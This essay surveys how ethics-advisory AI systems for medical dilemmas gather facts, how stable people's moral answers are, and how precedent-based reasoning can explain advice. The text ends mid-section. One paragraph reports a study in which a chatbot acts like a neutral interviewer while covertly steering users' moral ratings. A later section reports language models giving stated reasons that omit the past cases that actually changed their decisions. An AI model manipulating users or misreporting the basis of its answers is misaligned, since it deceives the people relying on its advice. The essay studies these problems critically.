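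Models seem to identify more of what matters in a moral dilemma when they write a checklist than when they write an analysis. *MoReBench* (2025) is a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should contain. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested three leading models on it. The models covered 68% to 72% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance, when they analysed a dilemma, and 84% to 89% when they wrote a checklist themselves.

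These figures may overstate how well the models did. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% with its checklists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%. This suggests that a list can score well by including points that apply to almost any dilemma. Another language model did the scoring, and it may have matched points too loosely.

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that the models and the philosophers had each missed, using 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. By a fairly strict count, a model's checklist lacked on average 2.3 points that the philosophers had included, and contained 5.2 that they had not. This favours using both to prepare an ethics adviser's questions. A model could draft the questions for a type of dilemma, and ethicists could remove the useless ones and add any that were missing. The interface could then put the same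 questions to every doctor, so that asking about the family, for example, would not depend on a model generating that question at the right moment.

The most relevant recent work tests interviews by language models only on medical facts, but the gaps are worrying for ethics too. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), an evaluation of models in medical consultations, includes an example in which a model scored 4.5 for its questioning but only 2.0 for how much it covered. It asked again about heart failure when it already had that information, but never asked about allergies, social history or mental status. It also failed to follow up when the patient was vague about when symptoms had begun. A doctor would learn about outside pressure and inner constraints from the patient's social history and mental status, so a model that skipped them could not answer two of MedEthEx's three questions about autonomy.

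*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) warns that useless questions prolong a consultation without improving the decision, and that handing too many cases to clinicians delays care and adds to their work. The paper tests clinical models on synthetic cases with incomplete evidence, and distinguishes asking for information from handing over the case. Simpler tests count both as abstaining, which hides differences between models.

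A question is worth asking if some plausible answer would change the advice. For moral situations, ClarifyDelphi, a 2023 system by Pyatkin and colleagues, rewarded a model for asking questions whose possible answers would lead to different judgements. For the religious patient, a question about his family would earn a high reward, while a question about his occupation would probably earn a low one.

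Sometimes nobody can find out the answer. *MoReBench*'s guidelines for philosophers allow an analysis to state an assumption and what would follow from a different one. An adviser could likewise recommend accepting the refusal if the patient would still refuse without his family's influence, and trying again if he wouldn't. This is more useful than giving no advice, and it shows the doctor what to find out.

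Questions can also influence the person who answers them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot whose instructions begin like a careful interviewer's. It restates an event neutrally and asks about the reasons for the user's moral rating, including the key facts, people's intentions and whether the consequences are reversible. It then offers considerations that all favor moving the rating in one direction, without openly telling the user to change it. A doctor would struggle to distinguish this chatbot from an honest one during the first few questions. This is another reason to prefer a fixed list of questions that ethicists have approved, and to have doctors record the facts before the program comments on them.

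### Questions for a justice dilemma

When two patients need the same intensive-care bed, the interface has to collect comparable facts about both of them, and about other people the committee has overlooked. The committee could begin with these questions.

About each claimant, in the same words:

- How likely is this patient to survive with the bed, and how likely without it? How uncertain are these estimates, and did the same person make them for everyone?
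- How long would the patient probably live after surviving, and what does the patient think of that life?
- How many days would the patient need the bed?
- Could the patient get similar treatment elsewhere, for instance through a transfer?
- Does the patient want the treatment, and how does the committee know?

About people who are not present:

- Who else will probably need the bed while one of these patients occupies it?
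- Are there patients with a similar claim whom nobody has referred, such as those in a smaller hospital without intensive care?
- Who has spoken for each claimant, and who has nobody to speak for them?

About the decision itself:

- Has the hospital adopted a policy for such cases, and which facts does it exclude?
- What did the committee decide about similar patients before, and did it choose them or draw lots?
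- Can the committee reconsider if a patient's condition changes?

The number of days a patient needs the bed can matter more than any other answer. The bed would raise patient A's chance of survival from 0 to 0.40 and patient B's from 0.50 to 0.95, so the gains are almost equal. But suppose A would need it for 20 days and B for 5. If patients like B keep arriving and have no other bed, four of them could use this one in those 20 days, for 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 additional survivors, compared with 0.40 if A gets it. A committee that cares mainly about saving lives would no longer find this a close decision, but it couldn't learn this from a form that covered only A and B.

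Which facts are worth finding out depends on the committee's policy. Suppose B is in another hospital, and the committee knows only that B's chance without the bed is between 0.3 and 0.6. The bed would then raise B's chance by 0.35 to 0.65. A committee that wants to maximise survivors should telephone the other hospital, because B should get the bed only if the gain is more than A's 0.40. A committee that gives priority to whoever is worse off without the bed doesn't need to call, since A has no chance without it. Neither does a committee that always draws lots.

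Answers will be missing more often for absent claimants, so the form needs an "unknown" option that the program does not treat as zero. If the program recorded B's unknown chance of surviving without the bed as 0, B would appear to be as badly off as A and to gain 0.95 from treatment. If it recorded B's chance of surviving with the bed as 0, B would appear certain to die even with treatment.

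## How far can the answers people give be relied on?

In MedEthEx's test case, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, risking some harm and some loss of quality of life, neither severe. The system's advice depends on whether accepting the refusal scores +2 or +1 for respect for autonomy.

| | Fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy scores: accept, try again | +2, −1 | +1, −1 |
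| Autonomy differential for accepting | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Other differentials for accepting (nonmaleficence, beneficence) | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Advice | Accept | Try again |

When the autonomy differential falls to 2, the case has the same numbers as that of the man who denies his cancer (Training Case 4 in the conference paper), and the program advises the doctor to try again.

The test case is typical in this respect. For 16 of the 18 combinations of answers that MedEthEx's rule covers, a single change can reverse the advice, either to the answer on autonomy or by one level in harm or benefit. The two exceptions are fully autonomous refusals that involve no harm and at most a small loss of benefit.

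The rule should give different advice when a doctor correctly reports that a refusal was made under pressure. The problem arises if the doctor would have answered differently a day later, or if a colleague would have. Most of the relevant studies asked laypeople which of two patients should get a kidney, so they are better evidence about the verdicts in a case base than about a doctor's description of a patient.

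### Do people repeat their own moral choices?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put the same questions to the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, which used more complicated patients.

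A person's stability on a pair is the share of their answers that match the choice they made most often. It cannot fall below 50%. These are the results of the second study:

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Hard pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

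A stability of 86% allows more disagreement between a person's own answers than one might expect. Someone who chooses one patient 86% of the time and the other 14% has about a 24% chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of giving different answers on two random occasions.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact. Closeness of the decision predicted instability, with people wavering most when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Haste does not seem to be the cause, because on hard pair 2, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, because the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five facts and people's answers were still 99% stable.

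They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people on about 73%, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people. But the method exaggerates the inconsistency, since even models of a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%. Real people fell about 9 points short of that.

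The samples were small, but a later study by some of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar results. It analysed answers from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, and again repeated six pairs in every session. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual choice, with more differences on pairs that involved more trade-offs. Another 823 people had passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average, so the figures may slightly understate how inconsistent people's answers are.

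### Noise or a change of mind?

A person may answer the same question differently on different days because they were tired on one of them, or because they thought about the question in between. An ethics adviser should ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from those caused by reflection. Keswani and colleagues tried to separate the two by checking whether people's answers to all 60 pairs in a session followed the same pattern as in other sessions.

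They divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to each session.

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The sizes of these groups don't show how common instability is, because splitting people at the median labels about half of them unstable however consistent they are. The differences between the groups are more informative. People with stable answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. The 55 people with unstable answers but a stable model kept using many facts in roughly the same way, so the variation in their answers looks like noise around a settled view. The 153 who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much importance they gave to different facts, and answered faster than the 55.

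This still doesn't show which changes deserve respect. Someone who uses fewer facts in the fifth session may have worked out what matters, or may be bored and looking only at the number of children. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from people's choices alone and need to collect their reasons too.

Models trained on a single participant's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, the models also tended to get worse as more questions separated the training from the test. METHAD's team drew on published cases and the judgements of its own ethicists, who had presumably thought harder than survey participants. It would still be worth asking those ethicists to judge a sample of the 69 cases again, because a program cannot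 be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with their own earlier judgements.

### Reasons that the offered facts cannot express

Some answers look inconsistent only because the program cannot represent the reason behind them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets rules for kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. For example, several considered a patient's waiting time only when it approached five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live that long on average. Three cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many.

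Suppose that someone of this last kind judges two pairs:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 child, 10 years of life gained | No children, 15 years gained | A |
| Pair 2 | 2 children, 10 years of life gained | 1 child, 15 years gained | B |

In both pairs, A has one more child and would gain five fewer years. A program that gives each child and each year a fixed weight has to favour the same patient both times, so it would treat one of the answers as noise. But the person has followed a clear rule that puts a parent before a patient without children, and otherwise favours the patient who would gain more years. GenEth would do better, because its check for contradictions would flag the two pairs and the ethicist could add a feature for whether the patient has any children.

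Four interviewees also changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while explaining their view. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't count, but then faced a hard choice between two patients and began to treat those hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements. Some of them wanted more information, and people in that position may make different assumptions on different days. A survey that records only choices would show all of this as instability.

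Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each kind of reasoning is, but they make it unlikely that carelessness explains all of the 6% to 20%.

These problems also affect active learning, a popular way of shortening questionnaires in which a program uses earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. These questions are often close calls, where Boerstler and colleagues found people least consistent. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people with various failings and compared two active learning methods with choosing questions at random.

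In one simulation, the simulated person began to consider only the most important fact partway through the questions. With five facts and a change after 10 questions, the better active method was again ahead of random questions within about 10 more questions. With ten facts and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method beat random questions in the rest of the 50, and at times they did worse. The advantage also shrank when the simulated person used facts that the program didn't have. The better method coped with occasional slips on close calls, as long as the underlying weights stayed fixed. The simulations involved no real people, so they can identify possible problems but not how often they occur. For an ethics adviser, saving ten questions would not be worthwhile if it meant building the case base on the ten least stable answers.

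### Do two people describe the same case alike?

Even a perfectly consistent doctor may describe a patient differently from how a colleague would. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gives some figures on such differences, from three people who annotated the same 100 everyday dilemmas. They recorded the status of a person described in each dilemma, what would be best for that person, and which action was preferable overall.

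The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two of the annotators chose the same action in 65% of the dilemmas. Since they would have agreed on about half by chance, their kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

| What the three annotators recorded | Kappa |
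|---|---|
| What is best for the person described | 0.92 |
| The person's status | 0.71 |
| Which action is preferable (two sets of judgements) | 0.32 and 0.36 |

People agreed much more about the person in the story than about what to do. This is mildly encouraging for MedEthEx, which asks the doctor for facts and leaves the moral weighing to a rule. But calling a patient "fully autonomous" is partly a factual description and partly a moral judgement, and these figures don't show where between 0.3 and 0.9 agreement on it would fall. A hospital could find out in an afternoon by giving ten doctors the same twenty patient histories and comparing their answers.

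Small disagreements also add up. If two doctors agreed on each of MedEthEx's five answers 90% of the time, independently, they would agree on all five for only 59% of patients. For METHAD's twenty inputs, the figure would be 12%. Many of these differences would leave the advice unchanged, and METHAD's output would often change only slightly. MedEthEx needs fewer answers, but a single wrong one can reverse its advice.

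Answers also vary with the wording and order of the questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review decades of research on this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on how companies train chatbots on people's ratings. People choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than about a 10% mortality rate, though the information is the same. The order of presentation and irrelevant alternatives also influence their choices. People may also choose one option over another but then rate the rejected option higher. A case base built from ratings could therefore contain different verdicts from one built from comparisons, even with the same ethicists and patients.

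When two patients need the same bed, the form should at least state both prognoses in the same terms. If one doctor writes that A has a 40% chance of surviving and another writes that B has a 5% chance of dying, the committee has to compare different wordings as well as different prognoses.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some disagreements remain even when each person answers consistently. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same ratings every time, but is answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Likewise, two doctors may each be consistent but apply different standards, with one calling a refusal fully autonomous if the patient understands the consequences and the other also requiring that nobody has pressured the patient. MedEthEx reduces this risk by splitting autonomy into three questions, though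 people may still interpret "pressure" differently.

### Cases that already point to what matters

All the kidney studies gave participants a short table of facts that somebody had already selected as relevant, whereas a doctor starts with a patient and has to work out which facts are relevant. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, raises the same objection to tests of language models. They reviewed 69 papers and found that all but possibly one gave the models scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stood out. In their view, this does "99% of the work" for the model and tests it on the rest. The skill these tests leave out, which they call moral sensitivity, is the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation. Only three of the papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

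Kilov and colleagues explain that the writer of a scenario leaves out details such as the weather and the furniture, chooses words such as "steal" or "lie" that already carry a judgement, and ends with a choice between two actions. Readers also assume that anything a short text mentions is there for a reason.

The objection applies equally to a case base. Somebody has to notice what is morally relevant before they can write "A competent adult refuses an antibiotic because of his long-standing religious beliefs". The doctor may have met a tired man who asked twice about the cost of parking and whose brother answered most of the questions. Whoever writes the case has to notice that the brother matters and that the parking probably doesn't, unless money is a reason for the refusal. If nobody notices, MedEthEx will apply its rule correctly to an inaccurate description of the patient.

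The stability figures may be too favourable for real consultations, because two doctors can differ in what they notice as well as in how they judge it. But a doctor who has talked to a patient for half an hour knows far more than a survey participant with five facts and nothing at stake, and may hold a firmer view. The kidney studies can't show which effect is larger.

The evidence is mixed on whether a language model could notice the morally relevant features of a case. In the 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues, several models did worse than laypeople once irrelevant details surrounded the important facts. A newer test is more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then repeated the request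 after adding emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories.

The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the lists from the clean and cluttered versions of the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

The method measures whether a model's list stays the same, not whether it is right. As the paper acknowledges, a model that gave the same generic list for every case would pass. So would one that always overlooked the brother. Averaging can also hide the kind of omission that matters most to an adviser. Suppose a clean case yields ten features. In the cluttered version, nine have a match at 0.90, but the tenth is missing and its nearest match is 0.60. The average falls only from 0.90 to 0.87, yet if the missing feature were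 outside pressure, its omission would be enough to reverse MedEthEx's advice.

The moral problems in the clean cases were also easy to spot, because the researchers had chosen those cases as the clearest examples of each moral theme. The result is good evidence that 2026 models can ignore irrelevant details around an obvious moral problem, but weaker evidence that they would find one that isn't obvious.

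### What would make the answers more reliable?

Asking the same question again is the most direct remedy, but the timing matters. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues showed a message after each choice that named the patient about to get the kidney and asked for confirmation. People went back to the question in fewer than 2% of cases, even on the hard pairs, where 12% to 14% of their answers over two weeks went against their usual choice. An immediate confirmation prompt therefore catches little more than accidental clicks. Ethicists who build a case base can easily judge some cases again a week later, preferably in different words and a different order. A doctor who needs advice the same day can't wait that long, but a colleague could answer the questions separately.

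It seems better to ask inconsistent ethicists what changed than to discard their answers, since the interviews show that some of them will have a reason worth adding to the case. Discarding answers can also change the results a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful requests to chatbots, the majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. Consistent people are not necessarily better judges. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people who took more facts into account gave less stable answers, as did, to a lesser extent, people who took longer to answer. A panel chosen for consistency would therefore favour people who decide quickly on one or two facts.

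An adviser can also show how easily a different answer would change its advice. The link between close calls and unstable answers supports this, although none of these studies tested whether such a warning improves decisions. A general warning would be useless in MedEthEx because it would appear for 16 of the 18 combinations. The program should instead name the answer its advice depends on, such as whether anyone is pressuring the patient.

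It helps to let people answer "not sure". Surveys get markedly different results when they let people say that they don't know, which suggests that many people otherwise invent an answer. If a doctor is unsure whether a refusal is fully autonomous, MedEthEx could apply its rule twice, first assuming that it is and then assuming that it isn't. In two of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the advice is to accept the refusal either way. In the other seven, the program should withhold its advice until someone has talked to the patient again. However, a busy doctor may tick "not sure" to save time, and would then get no advice in most cases.

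Asking several people makes the answer more reliable if their errors are independent. Suppose three doctors have the same usual answer and each gives it 86% of the time. A majority vote then produces that answer about 95% of the time. Voting helps much less when people really disagree. On hard pair 2, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient, and a larger panel would mainly give a more precise estimate of that nearly even split. Voting also doesn't help if all three doctors have overlooked the brother.

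The doctors should also answer before they hear from each other. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a preregistered study of 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas, links people's judgements to both how certain a group is and how controversial the dilemma is. If three doctors have already discussed the patient, their answers may therefore provide little more information than one doctor's answer. If they answer separately and their answers differ, the program can show them which question they answered differently so that they can ask the patient about it.

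## How can a system explain its advice, and is the explanation true?

If the doctors agree about the patient and MedEthEx advises them to accept his refusal, they may want to know what made the program give this advice or whether the advice is sound. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) describes a seminar working group that separated these questions, using "explanation" for how a system reached its decision and "justification" for an argument that the decision is reasonable. In the group's example, a program predicts whether a patient will be alive in five years. Even if nobody can find out why it predicted survival, someone can still argue that the prediction is reasonable, and that argument may have nothing to do with what the program calculated.

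### Four explanations of one refusal

MedEthEx's test case is the religious refusal that risks no severe harm. Only one of the program's four clauses supports accepting the refusal, and it requires autonomy to favour the action by at least 3. In ordinary language, the doctor should accept the refusal because it is fully autonomous.

Anderson and Anderson point out that a program can trace each clause to the cases that produced it and cite those cases to support its advice. This clause comes from the case of the religious patient who refused a life-saving antibiotic. Citing that case helps because the patient in the test case has less to lose than the religious patient did.

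A correct trace can still be incomplete. When GenEth's driver brakes for the bale of hay, taking control is better by 1 at preventing a collision and by 4 at preventing imminent harm to people. Either difference is enough under the final principle, but Anderson and Anderson link the case only to the collision clause. A driver who asked why the car took over would be told about the collision but not about the imminent harm to people. Listing every clause that holds would be better.

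METHAD can't explain its advice with clauses, but it can plot how beneficence and respect for autonomy shift its recommendation in opposite directions for this patient. Meier and colleagues chose this kind of network partly because people decide what each node represents, whereas in a deep neural network the meaning of each neuron is determined internally.

However, METHAD has more links than training cases, and its team trained many versions. Two versions could agree about a patient while giving autonomy quite different weights. Each plot would be accurate for its own version, but a doctor who saw both would reasonably wonder which to believe.

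ProEthica explains why it retrieved a precedent. If a hospital loaded medical cases into it, the system might trace a high similarity score to two components, a competent patient and a duty to respect refusals. The doctor could then judge whether these similarities matter most. But the explanation does not support either action until someone decides how much weight the precedent deserves.

### When does a past decision settle a new case?

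Judges in common law countries face this problem daily. Horty (2025), in the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent*, illustrates it with an example about a family. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch TV because Emma is nine, although she has not finished her dinner. The next day Jack refuses the same request from Max, who is twelve and has finished neither his dinner nor his homework. Max objects that children aged nine or over may stay up.

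Jack can distinguish the two cases by pointing out a relevant difference between them. On a common view of precedent, he narrows Jo's rule so that it excludes children who have not done their homework. He cannot narrow it to children who have finished their dinner, because the new rule must still let Emma stay up.

Horty's own account, the reason model, starts from what a decision reveals about the importance of reasons. A factor is a relevant fact that favours one side. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side, and adding factors to it never makes it weaker. A decided case consists of its factors, its outcome and the reason given for that outcome. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), defines the priority that a decision sets as

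$$U <_c V \quad\text{if and only if}\quad U \subseteq X \ \text{and}\ R \subseteq V$$

Here $X$ is the set of factors in case $c$, $R$ is the reason for its outcome, $U$ is any reason for the losing side and $V$ is any reason for the winning side. The winning reason, and any reason that includes it, outranks every reason for the losing side that was present in that case. Later decisions must not contradict this ranking. A past case therefore requires the same outcome if the winning reason is present again and the losing side has no new factors.

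One can test MedEthEx in a similar way by comparing duty values. All nine combinations with a fully autonomous refusal support accepting it at least as strongly as the religious patient's case does, so that case settles them. The case of the patient with the virus settles two more. The cases of the cancer patient and the man with the facial growth together settle another five, in which the doctor should try again. The judged cases therefore settle 16 of the 18 combinations.

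The other two are refusals that are not fully autonomous and involve harm but no loss of benefit. For these, MedEthEx's advice to try again comes only from its preference for clauses that constrain few duties. A doctor should know whether the advice comes from judged cases or from this preference, and a clause trace alone does not show which.

### Two precedents and a new patient

Suppose a hospital has judged two refusals of treatment and now faces a third. The woman who refused a hip operation and the new patient are both invented.

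| Patient | Factors for accepting | Factors for trying again | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious patient | Understands the consequences; long-standing belief | Life in danger | Accept, because of his belief |
| Woman refusing a hip operation | Understands the consequences | Outside pressure (her husband threatens to leave) | Try again, because of the pressure |
| New patient | Understands the consequences; long-standing belief; has also refused in writing | Life in danger | Not yet decided |

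The doctor has to accept the new patient's refusal. The only factor against accepting it is the danger to his life, and the hospital has already ranked such danger below a belief like his. His written refusal makes the case for accepting even stronger. The woman's case doesn't support trying again here, because nobody is known to be pressuring him.

Then a nurse mentions that the patient's family would shun him for taking medicine. This outside pressure is another factor in favor of trying again, so the doctor can now distinguish the religious patient's case from this one. The precedents allow either action, but only for certain reasons.

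| Decision | Reason given | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | He understands the consequences | No | The woman's case ranked outside pressure above understanding |
| Accept | His long-standing belief | Yes | No case has ranked pressure above such a belief |
| Try again | His life is in danger | No | The religious patient's case ranked belief above danger |
| Try again | The pressure from his family | Yes | No case has ranked such a belief above pressure |

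This explanation is more demanding than a list of similar cases. A doctor who wants to try again has to give the family's pressure as the reason, and will probably talk to the patient about his family rather than repeat that he might die. Later doctors must then also try again with a similar believer under pressure, unless that patient has a further factor in favour of accepting the decision.

The model depends on people agreeing on what the factors are. It also treats pressure as either present or absent, although a family's disapproval is milder than a threat to shun someone. Horty extends the model to facts that come in degrees, which requires a more refined ranking of reasons.

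Canavotto and Horty proposed acquiring a machine's norms in this way in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). In a talk with the same title, Canavotto (2023) discussed a robot childminder as one possible application. Parents could settle questions as they arise instead of writing all the rules beforehand. An ethics committee could similarly have many doctors contribute to one ranking of reasons, each by deciding a case. WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems* describes a related project by Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, which runs until November 2028. It aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain.

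Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), use a genetic algorithm to estimate the weight of each reason from judged cases. In their example, someone has promised to eat a piece of cake but has a hungry niece nearby. The promise has a weight of 2 and the niece's hunger a weight of 3. Such numbers are easy to read, but when a program learns them from all the cases together, nobody can point to the decision that put hunger above promises. In the reason model, each such ranking comes from a specific case that people can examine and dispute.

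### What can the losing side be told?

Hospitals, like courts, sometimes make decisions that contradict each other. Canavotto studies a rule Horty suggested for this situation, that a new decision must not add new contradictions to the case base. Canavotto proves that under this rule at least one decision is always allowed, and the precedents never require both outcomes at once.

In one of Canavotto's examples, people who have moved abroad ask to change the country in which they pay income tax. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B also had a permanent job and an equally short stay, but she had a local bank account too, and she won because of her job. The two decisions contradict each other on whether the job outranks the short stay.

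Mr C has a permanent job and has also been in the country for a month, but he still owns a house in his home country. He must lose, because Mr A's case established that a permanent job is not enough after so short a stay. Mrs B's case does not help him, because she did not own a house in her home country.

A hospital could write a similar letter to the family of a patient who did not get an intensive-care bed. It would give the reason for choosing the other patient, cite a case in which someone with the same claim lost, and explain why a case that seems to help the family is different. If the stated difference was that the other patient could not move to another hospital, and the family learned that a transfer had been possible, they would have grounds to appeal. A letter that gave only the two patients' scores would give them much less to dispute.

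Sometimes the precedents allow both outcomes, and the committee has to admit in its letter that it made a choice. Where either choice would contradict some earlier case, Canavotto suggests comparing the numbers. One decision is better than another if fewer cases count against it and at least as many support it. But in a hospital, those numbers may mostly reflect which kinds of patient happened to arrive. The model also has only two sides, so a committee with five claimants would have to compare them in pairs. And consistency with earlier decisions won't reassure a family that thinks the hospital's theory of justice is wrong.

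The checking is easy for a computer. Ten factors on each side give about a million pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto shows that a program can work through the decided cases instead, which takes at most 150 comparisons if there are 50 cases for each outcome.

### Does a faithful explanation justify the advice?

MedEthEx's clause trace is faithful because the clause it cites did produce the advice, which anyone can check by hand. But the trace is just as faithful when the doctor has described the patient wrongly and the advice is bad.

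Citing the training case supports the advice less than it seems to, because the program built the clause to fit that case and would have built one to fit a mistaken verdict equally well. To justify the advice, someone has to argue that the ethicists were right about the religious patient and that the new patient does not differ in a way that matters. The trace is still valuable because the doctor can see from it which verdict to argue about.

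### What moves a language model's decision?

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. To find out what influenced the answer, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the answer changes.

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with past cases. They used commercial requests, such as refund and warranty claims, under nine public policies that they had paraphrased. They selected 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then gave the model each request with the policy and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. Some near-copies had facts that clearly called for approval, and others had facts that clearly called for denial. The researchers marked all three as approved, marked all three as denied, or showed no decisions.

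In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts when it was shown no past cases. It approved the request every time after seeing three weaker claims marked as approved, including one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, and never approved it when the same claims were marked as denied.

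The paper prints DeepSeek's reason for approving the request, which is that the advertised hot water "does not function". After seeing three stronger claims without decisions, such as a flat with no running water, DeepSeek always denied the request and called the problem a minor inconvenience. Neither printed reason mentions the past cases that had changed the answer. The paper prints only one shortened reason for each of these conditions, so these examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

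Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5% without past cases. With them, the rates were as follows.

| Decisions shown with the past cases | Past cases that call for approval | Past cases that call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Some of this looks like sensible reasoning from precedent. Consistency favours refunding a claim if the company has refunded a weaker one, and refusing a claim if it has refused a stronger one. Approval rates were highest in the first situation and lowest in the second. But approving a strong claim doesn't settle whether to approve a weaker one, so it should not count against the weaker claim, yet approvals fell to 40.0% in that situation. The model also had instructions to apply the written criteria, which should have limited the influence of wrongly recorded decisions.

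Warnings reduced the influence of past decisions but did not remove it. In a separate run, changing the past decisions from denied to approved raised approvals by 39.0 percentage points. The increase fell to 21.8 points when the instructions warned that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria. It fell to 29.1 points when the instructions told the model not to rely on past decisions at all.

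Yao and colleagues repeated the main comparison with six other models. The next table shows changes in approval in percentage points. Each cell has two figures, one for each set of past cases the researchers wrote. The cases in the second set differed from the request only on the disputed point. Brackets mark effects that could be due to chance.

| Model | Decisions changed from denied to approved | Facts changed from calling for denial to calling for approval, no decisions shown |
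|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1, +51.9 | −23.8, (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4), (−3.6) | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8), (+2.3) | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1), −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

Opus, Terra and Sol did not copy the recorded decisions, but the facts of the past cases greatly affected their answers. The models may have identified what the request lacked compared with the stronger claims, or they may simply have applied a higher standard after seeing those claims, and the data fit both explanations.

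Precedents can also make a good model worse. When a keyword search picked the precedents and their recorded decisions were correct, Opus's rate of agreement with a panel of human annotators was 19.7 points lower than without precedents, and Sol's was 15.4 points lower. The annotators were judging close calls, so their answers are an imperfect standard.

Real case bases rarely contain near-copies of a new problem. When the precedents given to DeepSeek were variants of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions dropped to 6.3 points, which could be chance, but the facts still moved approvals by 16.7 points. If a hospital's advice system gives precedents to a language model, the hospital should therefore test the same dilemma with different precedents. If the advice changes but the stated reason never mentions the precedents, the doctor should not treat that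 reason as the explanation.

### Moral reasoning or moral language?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied moral explanations directly. They gave 13 language models six classic dilemmas, including one about a doctor telling the truth, and collected more than 600 answers. Other language models then sorted the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to acting on universal principles.

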